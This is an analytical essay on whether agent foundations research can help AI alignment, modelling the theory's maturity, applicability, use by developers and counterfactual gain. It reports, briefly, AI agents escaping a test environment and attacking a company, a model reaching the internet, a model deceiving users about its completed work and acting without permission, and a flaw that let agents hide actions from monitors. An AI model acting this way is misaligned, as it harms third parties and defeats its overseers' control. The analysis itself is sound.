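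AI systems could help theorists by working out the consequences of candidate definitions, even if they never find a good one themselves. Suppose theory needs eight more years of serial time, and AI makes part of that work ten times as fast. If that part is half of the total, the minimum falls to 4.4 years, which is still too long for the three-year case. If it is 80%, the minimum falls to 2.2 years, and M in the three-year case rises from zero to 7% on the human route alone. That is almost six times the 1.2% that the invented probabilities give for AI researchers finishing the theory later. AI would have to speed up about 70% of the work to bring the minimum down to three years, and this threshold applies only if the help starts now and theorists can absorb the results as fast as the AI produces them.

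## Would a mature theory apply to the systems actually built?

A mature theory of agents might not fit the AI systems that developers build. The applicability factor A is the probability that a theory fits those systems, given that it is mature. The best published attempt to estimate A is from 2017, by Daniel Dewey, who then led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Dewey assessed highly reliable agent design (HRAD), MIRI's theory programme, after he and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for it. He expected some of his assessment to be wrong, but he didn't know which parts.

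### Dewey's three probabilities

Dewey thought HRAD had about a 25% chance of being applicable to early advanced AI. He lowered this to about 20% because so few AI researchers supported the work. The 20% was his probability that a mature version of HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned systems around the time advanced AI became possible, if people did relatively little other alignment research. He lowered his estimate to about 10% after accounting for other alignment research, and considered that the right number for making decisions.

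All three numbers are conditional on the theorists succeeding, and Dewey didn't estimate how likely that was. Multiplying his 10% by the 17% chance of maturity in the running example's ten-year case gives 1.7%. The numbers also include different factors of the product. The 25% is closest to A alone. The 20% includes some of the use factor U and the counterfactual gain G, because a theory that fits doesn't help until developers use it, and the 10% includes more of G. Using 10% for A and then multiplying by G therefore counts the effect of other research twice.

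Dewey didn't explain how he got from 20% to 10%. He thought there was about a 75% chance that other research was more promising than HRAD, mainly because he hoped AI systems could be trained to reason from human examples and feedback. If such research had a 75% chance of making HRAD unnecessary, whether or not HRAD applied, the 20% would fall to 5%. His 10% makes sense if HRAD would still be needed in about half of the cases where it applied.

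### Why he doubted the fit

Dewey understood HRAD as a search for complete descriptions of good reasoning, derived from axioms, ideally with arguments that no other description would be as satisfying. He couldn't find a case of anyone using such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two existing theories, AIXI and Solomonoff induction, came very close to what HRAD researchers wanted. AIXI is an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, and Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simple ones. Neither seemed to have been of practical use, although two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work. He thought that if axioms were going to help with advanced AI, some should already help with current AI.

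He also worried about approximation. An ideal reasoner needs far too much computing power, so engineers would have to approximate it, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Even an accurate description could be useless, because someone might show that a neural network approximates Solomonoff induction and still not know how the network works or when it will fail.

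Outside opinion pushed him in the same direction. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had arranged for seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five papers and results that MIRI considered among its best. Some of them found work that was novel and impressive, but Open Philanthropy concluded that HRAD had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other technical research, a conclusion it called "particularly tentative". MIRI pointed out that it had published only ten papers on its technical agendas in the relevant period, which left few to choose from.

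Dewey considered whether AI researchers were ignoring good work because MIRI stood outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style. He believed something like this had happened in philosophy, where MIRI's decision theory had few advocates even though the handful of philosophers he knew to have studied it seriously thought well of it. He knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had studied HRAD and been impressed by it. A few months later there was at least one such researcher, as MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes the funder's account of a "very positive review" of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher. The review is good evidence of the quality of the mathematics, but much weaker evidence that the mathematics describes trained networks.

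Despite his low estimate, Dewey wanted some HRAD work to continue. Few others would do it if MIRI stopped, and MIRI could expand as soon as it had more money. He also thought MIRI's researchers might be closer to the truth than he was, and that it would be wrong to put the chance of this as low as 1%. But he expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks, and HRAD did less to increase that number. He wanted enough HRAD work to find out whether it was more important than it looked. He thought MIRI's size at the time seemed about right for this, and he was ambivalent about funding more.

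After its $500,000 grant to MIRI in 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.75 million over three years in October 2017 and added about $2.65 million over two years in 2019. But these grants provide little evidence about A, because they were for general support and Open Philanthropy still saw much the same advantages and drawbacks in supporting MIRI in 2019 as before.

### Soares's reply

Nate Soares of MIRI answered that AIXI was a poor test of whether basic theory helps. AIXI combined ideas that the field already used, such as preferring simple hypotheses and searching possible sequences of actions, so people who knew those ideas learned little from it. He preferred the examples of Claude Shannon's work on information, Alan Turing's on computation, Thomas Bayes's on probability and Judea Pearl's on causation. Theories like these help engineers choose the right formal tools and judge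 whether they are making progress. Machine-learning researchers find Bayesian justifications for their methods useful, and Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be similarly useful.

Soares also argued that small mistakes early in a design can be very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. Programs still have security holes because of that choice. He thought a careful team with a flawed AI design was more likely to fail to get its system working, or to see that the system was misaligned and have no idea how to fix it in a reasonable time, than to cause a catastrophe.

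The C example fits best where designers write out how a system reasons. The developers of a neural network choose its structure, data and training objective, and the reasoning emerges from training. Some of those choices may be just as hard to reverse, but a theory to guide them would have to explain what kind of reasoning a training process produces. A theory of ideal reasoning under logical uncertainty doesn't do that by itself.

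Dewey suggested a way to make progress on the disagreement over whether a mature theory would apply to real systems. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, has to estimate the results of calculations that are too long to carry out, which is a practical case of logical uncertainty. Perhaps researchers working on highly reliable agent design (HRAD) could use their theory to work out how such a system might fail. Success would be much better evidence that the theory applies to real systems than another theorem about ideal reasoners.

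### How much has to fit?

Part of this dispute is about what the theory is for. The four positions that Rice and Manheim distinguish differ greatly in how well the theory must apply to the systems actually built.

| Aim | What the theory has to fit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | One kind of failure in some systems | The insight may be minor |
| Deconfusion | The general features of advanced systems | Loose concepts may not support conclusions about a particular network |
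| Precise specification | At least one advanced system, of any design | Developers have to build that system |
| Prediction | Every advanced system, including trained networks | Theorists have to find such a theory |

A predictive theory counts as mature only if it applies to whatever developers build. For someone pursuing such a theory, A is therefore close to 1 and nearly all the uncertainty is in M. Someone who aims for precise specification doesn't need a theory of neural networks, but A then depends on developers abandoning neural networks for a different kind of system. Two people can therefore set A at 0.9 and 0.05 and disagree only about what "mature" means.

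Dewey's 25% estimate is about complete, exact descriptions. Rice and Manheim read his criticism as aimed at precise specification or prediction, and they found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction. His estimate is less informative about deconfusion, where theorists hope only for clearer concepts.

Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build on it through two or more levels of abstraction, as economists try to do when they go from individual preferences to markets and from markets to inflation and recessions. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah thinks MIRI's theories will always be too imprecise for this. He argues that they might help people understand reasoning but probably won't support important, non-obvious conclusions about the systems developers are building. Paul Christiano has suggested that the details of good reasoning may be "messy", in which case no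 precise theory of it exists.

Defenders of foundational research don't expect all of it to carry over. In 2016 Yudkowsky predicted that the techniques people could adapt for a safe AI would have "very simple cores", and that the complicated parts would be left behind. John Wentworth, who does aim at prediction, compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics. In principle, physicists could calculate the behaviour of a gas from quantum mechanics alone, but in practice they need statistical mechanics to predict much of interest. Similarly, developers can read every number in a neural network and calculate its response to any input, yet they can't foresee much of what it will do.

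A theory can also fit one part of a system exactly without covering the rest. A commenter on Dewey's assessment gave the example of software in which several processes use the same data. Such processes can overwrite each other's work or wait for each other forever. Designers use temporal logic to state exact requirements, such as that a process that requests a resource will eventually get it, and then check the design against them. Temporal logic doesn't cover the program's memory use or the look of its screens, but it makes one difficult part of the design work much easier.

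### A theorem that covers trained agents

The closest recent link between agent theory and trained systems is a theorem by Richens and colleagues. They proved that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment, regardless of how developers trained it.

In this setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and each action moves it to a new state with some fixed probability. The agent receives goals written in temporal logic, such as reaching one state and then another. A goal's depth is the number of steps in it. The agent may be imperfect, but on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

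To see how behaviour can reveal a model, suppose that pushing a door opens it with a probability p that the observer doesn't know. The observer offers the agent a choice of two tasks. It can aim for at most r openings in 20 pushes, or for more than r, and it has to commit itself with its first action. When r is 0, a good agent aims for more than r, and when r is 19 it aims for at most r. If p is 30%, the better choice changes when r reaches 6. An observer who sees the agent change its choice there can estimate p as 6/20, or 30%, without looking inside the agent. Repeating the procedure for every state and action recovers the whole set of probabilities, each with an error of at most

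√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With a failure rate of 10% and goals of depth 51, the maximum error for an event with a probability of 50% is about 10.5 percentage points. At depth 501 it is 3.3 points. For an event with a probability of 1%, the maximum error at depth 51 is 2.1 points, about twice the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very competent and still have a poor model of rare events, which may be the ones that matter most for safety.

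The theorem by Richens and colleagues fits real systems better than most agent theory because it assumes only that an agent is competent, which people can measure. Classical decision theory assumes axioms of rationality that, as they note, current agents don't satisfy. They also tested their method for recovering an environment's transition probabilities on agents trained in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

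The theorem's other assumptions are more restrictive. The agent must see the complete state of its environment, the environment's rules must never change, and the agent must never act at random. The proof also shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. For alignment, the most serious limit is that the observer chooses the goals, whereas theorists worry about agents whose goals nobody knows. An agent that deliberately did badly on some tasks would also no longer meet the competence requirement.

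Eight months later, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the assumptions, extending the result to agents that sometimes act at random and environments that they see only in part, provided the failure rate is below one half. Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough to recover the world model of an agent that doesn't act at random. Cifuentes works at Dovetail Research, the largest of the three agent foundations groups in the 2025 headcount.

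The extension to partly visible environments is weaker than it sounds. The goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. In the proof, the best agent makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random. Cifuentes points out that an agent could succeed without knowing the underlying world if the goals referred to its observations, and that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. Real agents usually have to work from their observations and finish on time.

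"World model" also has a narrow meaning in both papers. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says people apply the term to predictors of how an environment changes, to video generators and to learned simulators, none of which has to capture every aspect of reality. Richens and colleagues recover only the probability of each next state, not what the agent values. They suggest that people could use such a model to check the plans of a more knowledgeable agent, and their theorem guarantees a more accurate model for a more capable agent. But they leave methods for larger systems to future research. Neither paper meets Dewey's standard of using a formal theory to find or fix a problem in a real system. Both weaken his broader doubt, though, because they show that theorists can prove something about agents designed without the theory.

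### Why A depends on timelines

Much of Dewey's 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different from the AI of 2017. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) had reported a consensus that MIRI's work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten of those years have passed, and the leading systems are still trained networks. The sooner transformative AI arrives, the less time developers have to replace these networks.

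This can be written as

A = s × a₁ + (1 − s) × a₂

where s is the probability that transformative AI resembles today's networks, a₁ is the chance that a mature theory fits such networks, and a₂ is the chance that it fits some other kind of system. Suppose a₁ is 5% and a₂ is 50%. The running example's values for A of 10%, 20% and 35% then imply that s is 89% for arrival in three years, 67% for ten years and 33% for 25 years.

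If theorists find better ways to connect their work to networks and a₁ rises to 20%, A becomes 23%, 30% and 40%. It more than doubles in the three-year case but rises by only a seventh in the 25-year case. The programme's total chance of success rises by 27% with the first set of weights and by 42% with the short-timeline weights. These inputs are invented, but the pattern holds whenever s falls over time, so theorists who expect AI soon have the strongest reason to work on theories of trained systems.

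There is some reason to put a₁ higher now than in 2017, when developers used neural networks mostly for narrow tasks such as recognising images or playing Go. Developers now run language models as agents that pursue a research goal for days. A theory of goal-directed behaviour is more relevant to these agents, even if nobody used it to build them.

David Manheim, Rice's co-author, gave another reason not to judge theory only by whether it fits the systems of the next few years. In an essay defending mathematical safety work, written soon after OpenAI announced its Superalignment project in 2023, he granted that agent foundations was unlikely to directly make AI safe within a few years, but argued that the first transformative systems would not be the last. He thought ordinary training methods might align systems near human level well enough for people to control them through oversight and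 limits on their use, optimistically for "a decade or even two". He doubted that the same methods would control systems far more capable than people, and thought theory could be invaluable by then.

If he is right, theorists have longer than the arrival date suggests. Ten extra years in the three-year case would bring their total to 950 researcher-years and raise M from 7% to 20%. The extra time might also raise A, because developers could use it to change how they build AI. But the later systems could be larger versions of today's networks, in which case the delay would help theorists finish their theory without making it fit any better. The argument also depends on the temporary safeguards holding, which is most doubtful when progress is fast.

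Manheim's remaining arguments depend less on A being high. One is that experimenters have often investigated problems that theorists identified first, and theory can help in this way even if only some of its concepts carry over. He also thought that supporting theory would take little away from other safety work, because research on language models was no longer badly short of money and people suited to mathematics were often not equally suited to experiments. That makes a low A easier to accept, because a theorist without comparable skill in experiments gives up less by working on theory that may never apply.

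## Would developers use a theory that was ready?

A theory that fits the systems developers build does nothing for safety until the developers use it. The use factor U, the probability that they do, splits into four steps, each conditional on the ones before:

U = P(know) × P(believe) × P(method in time) × P(accept the cost)

To use the theory, the leading developers have to hear of it and believe it. Their engineers then have to turn it into a way of training, testing or designing a system before transformative AI arrives, and their managers have to accept the resulting loss of speed or capability. In the running example, U is 0.3 if transformative AI arrives in three years, 0.5 if it arrives in ten and 0.6 if it arrives in 25. To reach those values, the probabilities of the four steps would have to average about 74%, 84% and 88% respectively.

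It is possible to commit the multiple-stage fallacy with only four steps, especially at the last one. Today's managers may accept little delay because of a general worry, but the managers in the fourth step already believe a theory that explains what could go wrong with their system, so they would probably accept a longer delay.

### How short timelines affect the first three steps

Developers employ alignment researchers who follow the literature, so they would probably hear of a finished theory. Safety practices also spread between companies. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies can copy the safety techniques a competitor publishes. He also asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he reports, those companies almost always become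 much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates name a practice mainly to seem a good cultural fit. This process takes time, so theorists who publish a few months before transformative AI arrives can't count on it.

Persuading developers to trust a new theory would be hard, because engineers tend to trust a method after it has worked on several generations of systems, and a short timeline leaves few generations to try it on. Developers also have to think they need the theory. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concedes that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on security and on isolating its models. People who think that should want a better theory. Mowshowitz attributes to Amodei the more confident view that good operations and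 moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. A manager with that view could accept every theorem and still see no reason to change how the company trains its models.

Even willing engineers need time to turn a theory into a method, so theorists have to finish some time before transformative AI arrives. If the engineering takes a year, theorists in the three-year case have two years, and M falls from 7% to 5%. In the 25-year case, M falls by less than one percentage point. This loss can go into either M or U, but not both.

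### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra money, computing power or time needed to build a system safely, or the capability lost by doing so, compared with building it in the fastest or cheapest way. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring, one part of this tax, takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

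Even a company rich enough to buy more computing power can't recover lost time. Anthropic has moved the start of its next model's pretraining, in which the network learns from a huge body of data, from November 2026 to January 2027. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei considers this delay of at least six weeks substantial, because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. A theory that took a year to put into practice would use up that whole lead, and probably the lead over Chinese developers as well.

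The alignment tax is larger when timelines are short. A six-month delay takes up a sixth of the remaining time if transformative AI is three years away, but only a fiftieth if it is 25 years away. Rivals also gain more capability in those six months when progress is fast.

### Would companies wait until they could show that a system was safe?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt argued that AI companies were unlikely to make such cases to a high standard if timelines were short. His standard was a risk of existential catastrophe below about 0.25% over a company's lifetime. He gave companies less than a 20% chance of meeting it if they built AI that outperformed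 top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks within four years.

Part of Greenblatt's argument was technical. A company would have to protect its models from theft by the most capable state hackers and rule out scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. He thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that the evidence would be favourable enough to lower his probability of scheming to about 3%. Getting from 3% to 0.25% would take a further twelvefold reduction. Procedures for controlling a model that might be scheming could help, but he saw perhaps a 40% chance that a company couldn't get even a tenfold reduction from them while staying competitive.

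He also considered whether earlier AI systems could do much of the safety work. On optimistic assumptions, they might add the equivalent of six years of research. Five of those years would come from systems that made research ten times as fast, and the company would need a safety case for those systems too.

The rest of the argument was about competition. Greenblatt expected no company to pause on its own merely because it couldn't make a high-assurance case, since the pause would probably last many years and end the company's place among the leaders. He didn't think even a comparatively responsible company should pause in most such situations, because it could use its AI to reduce the danger from less careful developers. He allowed for exceptions, such as when there was clear evidence that a model was badly misaligned, or when a company's leadership thought the risk was above 50%.

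Greenblatt's 20% isn't an estimate of U, because U assumes that theorists have already produced a mature theory that fits. Most of his technical argument is that nobody will have good enough methods within four years. His argument about competition still applies, and so does the need for security, since a theory of agents won't stop hackers. But a theory that let a company make its case after a few months of engineering would require far less of the company than a pause of many years.

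### Would developers prefer easier methods?

Developers might also pass over a good theory because other methods are easier. A commenter raised this worry in a discussion of one funder's grant to PIBBSS, an organisation that supports theoretical work on AI safety. Leading alignment methods rely on AI improving gradually, so that people can notice and correct mistakes. The commenter expected developers to use those methods even if good agent foundations research existed, because the methods are many times easier. In the commenter's view, humanity would then probably be fine if progress was gradual and would die if it was sudden.

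The commenter saw two ways this could turn out differently, though both seemed unlikely to them. Researchers might produce convincing evidence that sudden progress was coming, or theorists might find a method that beat the current ones even when progress was gradual. The second sets a high standard, because the theory would have to be better on ordinary engineering grounds.

If the commenter is right, developers are least likely to use the theory when it would help most. Suppose gradual and sudden progress are equally likely. Developers use the theory in 40% of the gradual cases (U = 0.4), where G is 0.02, and in 20% of the sudden cases (U = 0.2), where G is 0.3. Multiplying the average U of 0.3 by the average G of 0.16 gives 0.048, but the correct average of U × G is 0.034, almost 30% less.

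The funder replied that agent foundations seemed most useful if AI progress stalled, or if a moratorium gave people time to use AI systems for alignment research and existing theory helped them check the results. The commenter thought that helping to check results was the most persuasive argument for the work, but suggested leaving slow projects until people knew they had the extra time. That advice suits research that more staff can speed up. If theory needs eight years however many people work on it, a moratorium could end before work begun during it is ready.

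### What developers did in 2026

Developers' promises in 2025 were fairly strong. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* lists a company's commitment to identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models. In that version, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, much as Greenblatt's argument would predict.

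OpenAI, however, paused training several times that year. In July its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on the latest models it meant to deploy. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

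Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it did so because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

These decisions are weaker evidence for a high U than they first appear. Two of the pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's own models escaped their restrictions, which is close to the exception Greenblatt allowed for. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Astra decision was part of the "normal course" of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. A company incurs little alignment tax when it withholds a product its customers would dislike. The fixes may also have been incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI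 training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence, because Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. The company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and it will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones (Gangwar 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable".

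OpenAI has also moved towards safety cases. In its guidelines "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", published on 29 September, it asks developers to write a structured safety case before a frontier reinforcement-learning run, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. Several senior managers would review the case, and any of them could veto the run. The performance reviews of those in charge would take safety into account. The guidelines don't cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. That is far from Greenblatt's 0.25%, but by November the company counted safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

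How much a developer loses by being cautious depends on what its competitors do. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that the September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that they increasingly make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards. This matters for U because one careful developer may not be enough. If four leading companies each had a 70% chance of adopting a theory and decided independently, the chance that all four would adopt it is 24%. It would be closer to 70% if they followed one another, and laws or agreements could raise it further.

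### Delaying a model or changing the design

None of these decisions shows that developers would change the kind of system they build. A company that delays a model keeps its data, computing hardware and engineers' experience, and then continues much as before. OpenAI hoped to give the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra more reinforcement learning and develop later models from it. A new design could make much of that investment useless, and it would have to compete with neural networks that have had years of improvement. It could also take years to develop, much longer than the delays of 2026, which lasted days or weeks.

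Anthropic's new checks on algorithms come somewhat closer. According to Mathur, before the company uses a significant algorithmic advance in training, it now assesses whether the advance is safe and whether people can monitor the resulting models. If it turned down an advance that would have made its models more capable, it would be accepting the tax in the form of lost capability. But giving up one improvement is much easier than replacing the method that all of the company's products depend on.

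If a theory specifies a new design, the developers' decision to build that design can count towards either A or U. The table below counts it towards U. It compares four things a theory might supply, assuming arrival in three years. The probabilities are invented, and each row assumes a 90% chance that developers know of the theory.

| What the theory supplies | Believe | Method in time | Accept the cost | U |
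|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 52% |
| A proof about part of a system | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 29% |
| A training objective | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 23% |
| A new design | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7% |

With these numbers, developers are 72 times as likely to use the test as the new design. If the other factors were equal, the new design would have to lower the risk of catastrophe 72 times as much to be worth the same. More time helps the new design most. With 25 years, values of 0.95, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4 for the four steps would raise its U to 19%, and developers could then be at most about five times as likely to use the test. The running example's 0.3 for the three-year case is reasonable for theorists who hope to give developers something to add to their present methods, but much too high for those who want to replace neural networks.

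### What makes a theory easy to adopt

Developers can adopt a test without changing how they build the system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had missed. Staff turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. With a theory that predicted such failures, they could have written the tests earlier. Greenblatt worried that developers would ignore tests that indicated danger. The Astra decision is some evidence against that, although the danger was much smaller than the one he had in mind and the developer had less to lose by acting.

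A training objective can also fit into existing work, because developers already adjust the rewards they give their models. OpenAI, for example, is trying to make its reward models better at discouraging unsafe behaviour and to train its models to be more honest. Theorists could help by showing what a particular reward teaches a system to pursue, but managers would probably want evidence that a new objective didn't make the model less capable. Getting that evidence takes experiments on large models, which few theorists can run.

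A proof about part of a system is useful if the rest of the safeguards depend on that part. Monitoring is a good candidate. Altman and Brockman propose that developers show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. They want the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the proposal builds on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wants developers to agree on how much monitoring must improve before each threshold. But good results on one model don't guarantee that the next will be as easy to monitor. A proof of when monitorability carries over would answer a question developers are already asking.

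Such a result could support one step of a safety case, even if experiments had to support the others. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* cites an argument by Lucas Teixeira and colleagues that safety cases can help basic researchers, applied scientists and policymakers work together. It also quotes the objection that writing a safety case encourages researchers to look for reasons why a model is safe. Testable assumptions would reduce that danger, because if one failed, a manager with a veto would have a specific reason to stop the run.

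## How does the difficulty of alignment change the value of theory?

If alignment is hard, experiments on trained networks won't remove much of the risk, so a finished theory would prevent more harm and the counterfactual gain G rises. But the theoretical problems are probably hard too, so theorists are less likely to finish before transformative AI arrives, and the maturity factor M falls. Because these effects oppose each other, theory can be most valuable when alignment is only moderately difficult.

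The table gives an example with invented inputs. A and U are the same at every level of difficulty, so M × G is enough to compare the levels.

| Difficulty | M | G | M × G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Moderate | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.060 |
| Extreme | 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.005 |

In the easy case, theorists have an even chance of finishing a theory, but developers would avoid nearly all the risk without it. Dewey allowed for this possibility when he cut his estimate for highly reliable agent design (HRAD) from 20% to 10% because of other alignment research. In the extreme case, catastrophe is almost certain without a theory, but theorists have only a 1 in 200 chance of producing one.

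Someone who gives these levels probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 gets an average of 0.029. A pessimist who gives them 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8 gets 0.013. The pessimist thinks catastrophe is far more likely, yet values theory less than half as much. Most of the value comes from the moderate case for both people, and it supplies 68% of the pessimist's total despite having a probability of only 0.15. Multiplying by the ten-year values of A and U reduces the averages to 0.0029 and 0.0013.

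Averaging M and G separately and then multiplying gives far too high an answer here, because M and G move in opposite directions as difficulty increases. The first person's averages are 0.26 and 0.36, and their product is 0.093, more than three times the correct figure. For arrival dates, the same shortcut gave too low an answer. Anyone who imagines that theory is both fairly easy to finish and desperately needed may be combining a world where alignment is easy with one where it is hard.

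### When theory would be worth most in the extreme case

G can't exceed 1, so it can rise from 0.4 by a factor of at most 2.5, while M can fall by a much larger factor. If G is 0.95 and M is 6.3% in the extreme case, theory is worth as much there as in the moderate case. If M is higher than that, theory is worth most in the extreme case.

M could stay that high because M and G depend on the difficulty of different tasks. G depends on how far developers can get by experiment, and M on how hard it is to find a theory of agency. Agency might have a fairly simple mathematical description even if trained networks are treacherous. Yudkowsky's prediction that the useful techniques would have "very simple cores" fits this view. If M were 0.15 at every level, the pessimist's average would be 0.12 and the other person's 0.05, so the pessimist would now value theory more than twice as much as the other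 person does.

Assuming a 0.5% chance of finishing in the extreme case is also a strong claim. In the running example's ten-year case, it implies that each doubling of effort adds only a third of a percentage point to M, about a thirtieth of the usual baseline.

A and U could also vary with difficulty. For example, frightening accidents might make developers more willing to use a theory. But doubling U in the extreme case would raise that case's product only to the level of the easy case, so M matters much more.

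### The logistic success curve

In his MIRI dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky gives a separate reason for thinking that extra effort achieves little when success is unlikely. Amber, an investor, asks Coral, a computer security expert, to advise a drone company whose founder doesn't take security seriously. Amber argues that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would still be very valuable.

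Coral answers that effort usually multiplies the odds of success instead of adding percentage points. If the odds against a project are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still be 0.0% to one decimal place. But if a project starts with a 15% chance, it could make sense to look for ways to raise that to 30% or 80%.

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that:

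x = ln(p / (1 − p)), so p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

As *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains, this scale stretches out probabilities near 0 and 1, where small differences can matter a lot. If each unit of effort adds the same amount to x, p follows an S-shaped logistic curve. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and close to zero at either end. The table shows the effect of doubling the odds of success from different starting points.

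| Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 15% | 26.1% | 11.1 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

This affects G, because the three-level example assumes that a mature theory removes all the remaining risk. A more modest theory might multiply the odds of survival by ten. If the chances of survival without the theory are 98%, 60% and 5%, G becomes 0.018, 0.34 and 0.29. G is then highest at moderate difficulty, even before accounting for M, and holding M at 0.15 no longer makes theory most valuable in the extreme case. A pessimist therefore has a good reason to work on theory only if they expect it to solve most of the problem, and Yudkowsky's curve describes that kind of breakthrough poorly.

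### Counting progress in log-odds

By April 2022 Yudkowsky thought that humanity would almost certainly not survive advanced AI. He proposed that people judge their work by how much it raised the log-odds of survival, and called this "dying with dignity". He published the proposal on April Fools' Day, but Ladish had heard him make the same points on other days and so was confident that most of it was serious (*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, 2022).

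On a base-2 logarithmic scale, each doubling of the odds of survival counts as one bit. The scale was meant partly to motivate people, who find it hard to keep working on something that moves the chance of survival from 0% to 0%. Bits add up, so ten of them would raise a 0.1% chance of survival to 51%, but the first would add a tenth of a percentage point and the last would add 17 points. The value of a theorist's bit therefore depends on how many bits everyone else contributes, and it is very small if nothing else in the field is working.

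Measuring success in log-odds doesn't change which plan is best if people know each plan's overall chance of success, because log-odds rise whenever the probability rises. But it can mislead people who average log-odds over different possible worlds. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 90% chance of survival, or extremely hard, with a 0.1% chance. One project doubles the odds of survival in the hard world, and another raises them by half in the easy world. The first adds more log-odds on average (0.5 bits compared with 0.29), but the second adds 31 times as much to the overall chance of survival. Averaging the probabilities before converting to log-odds avoids this mistake.

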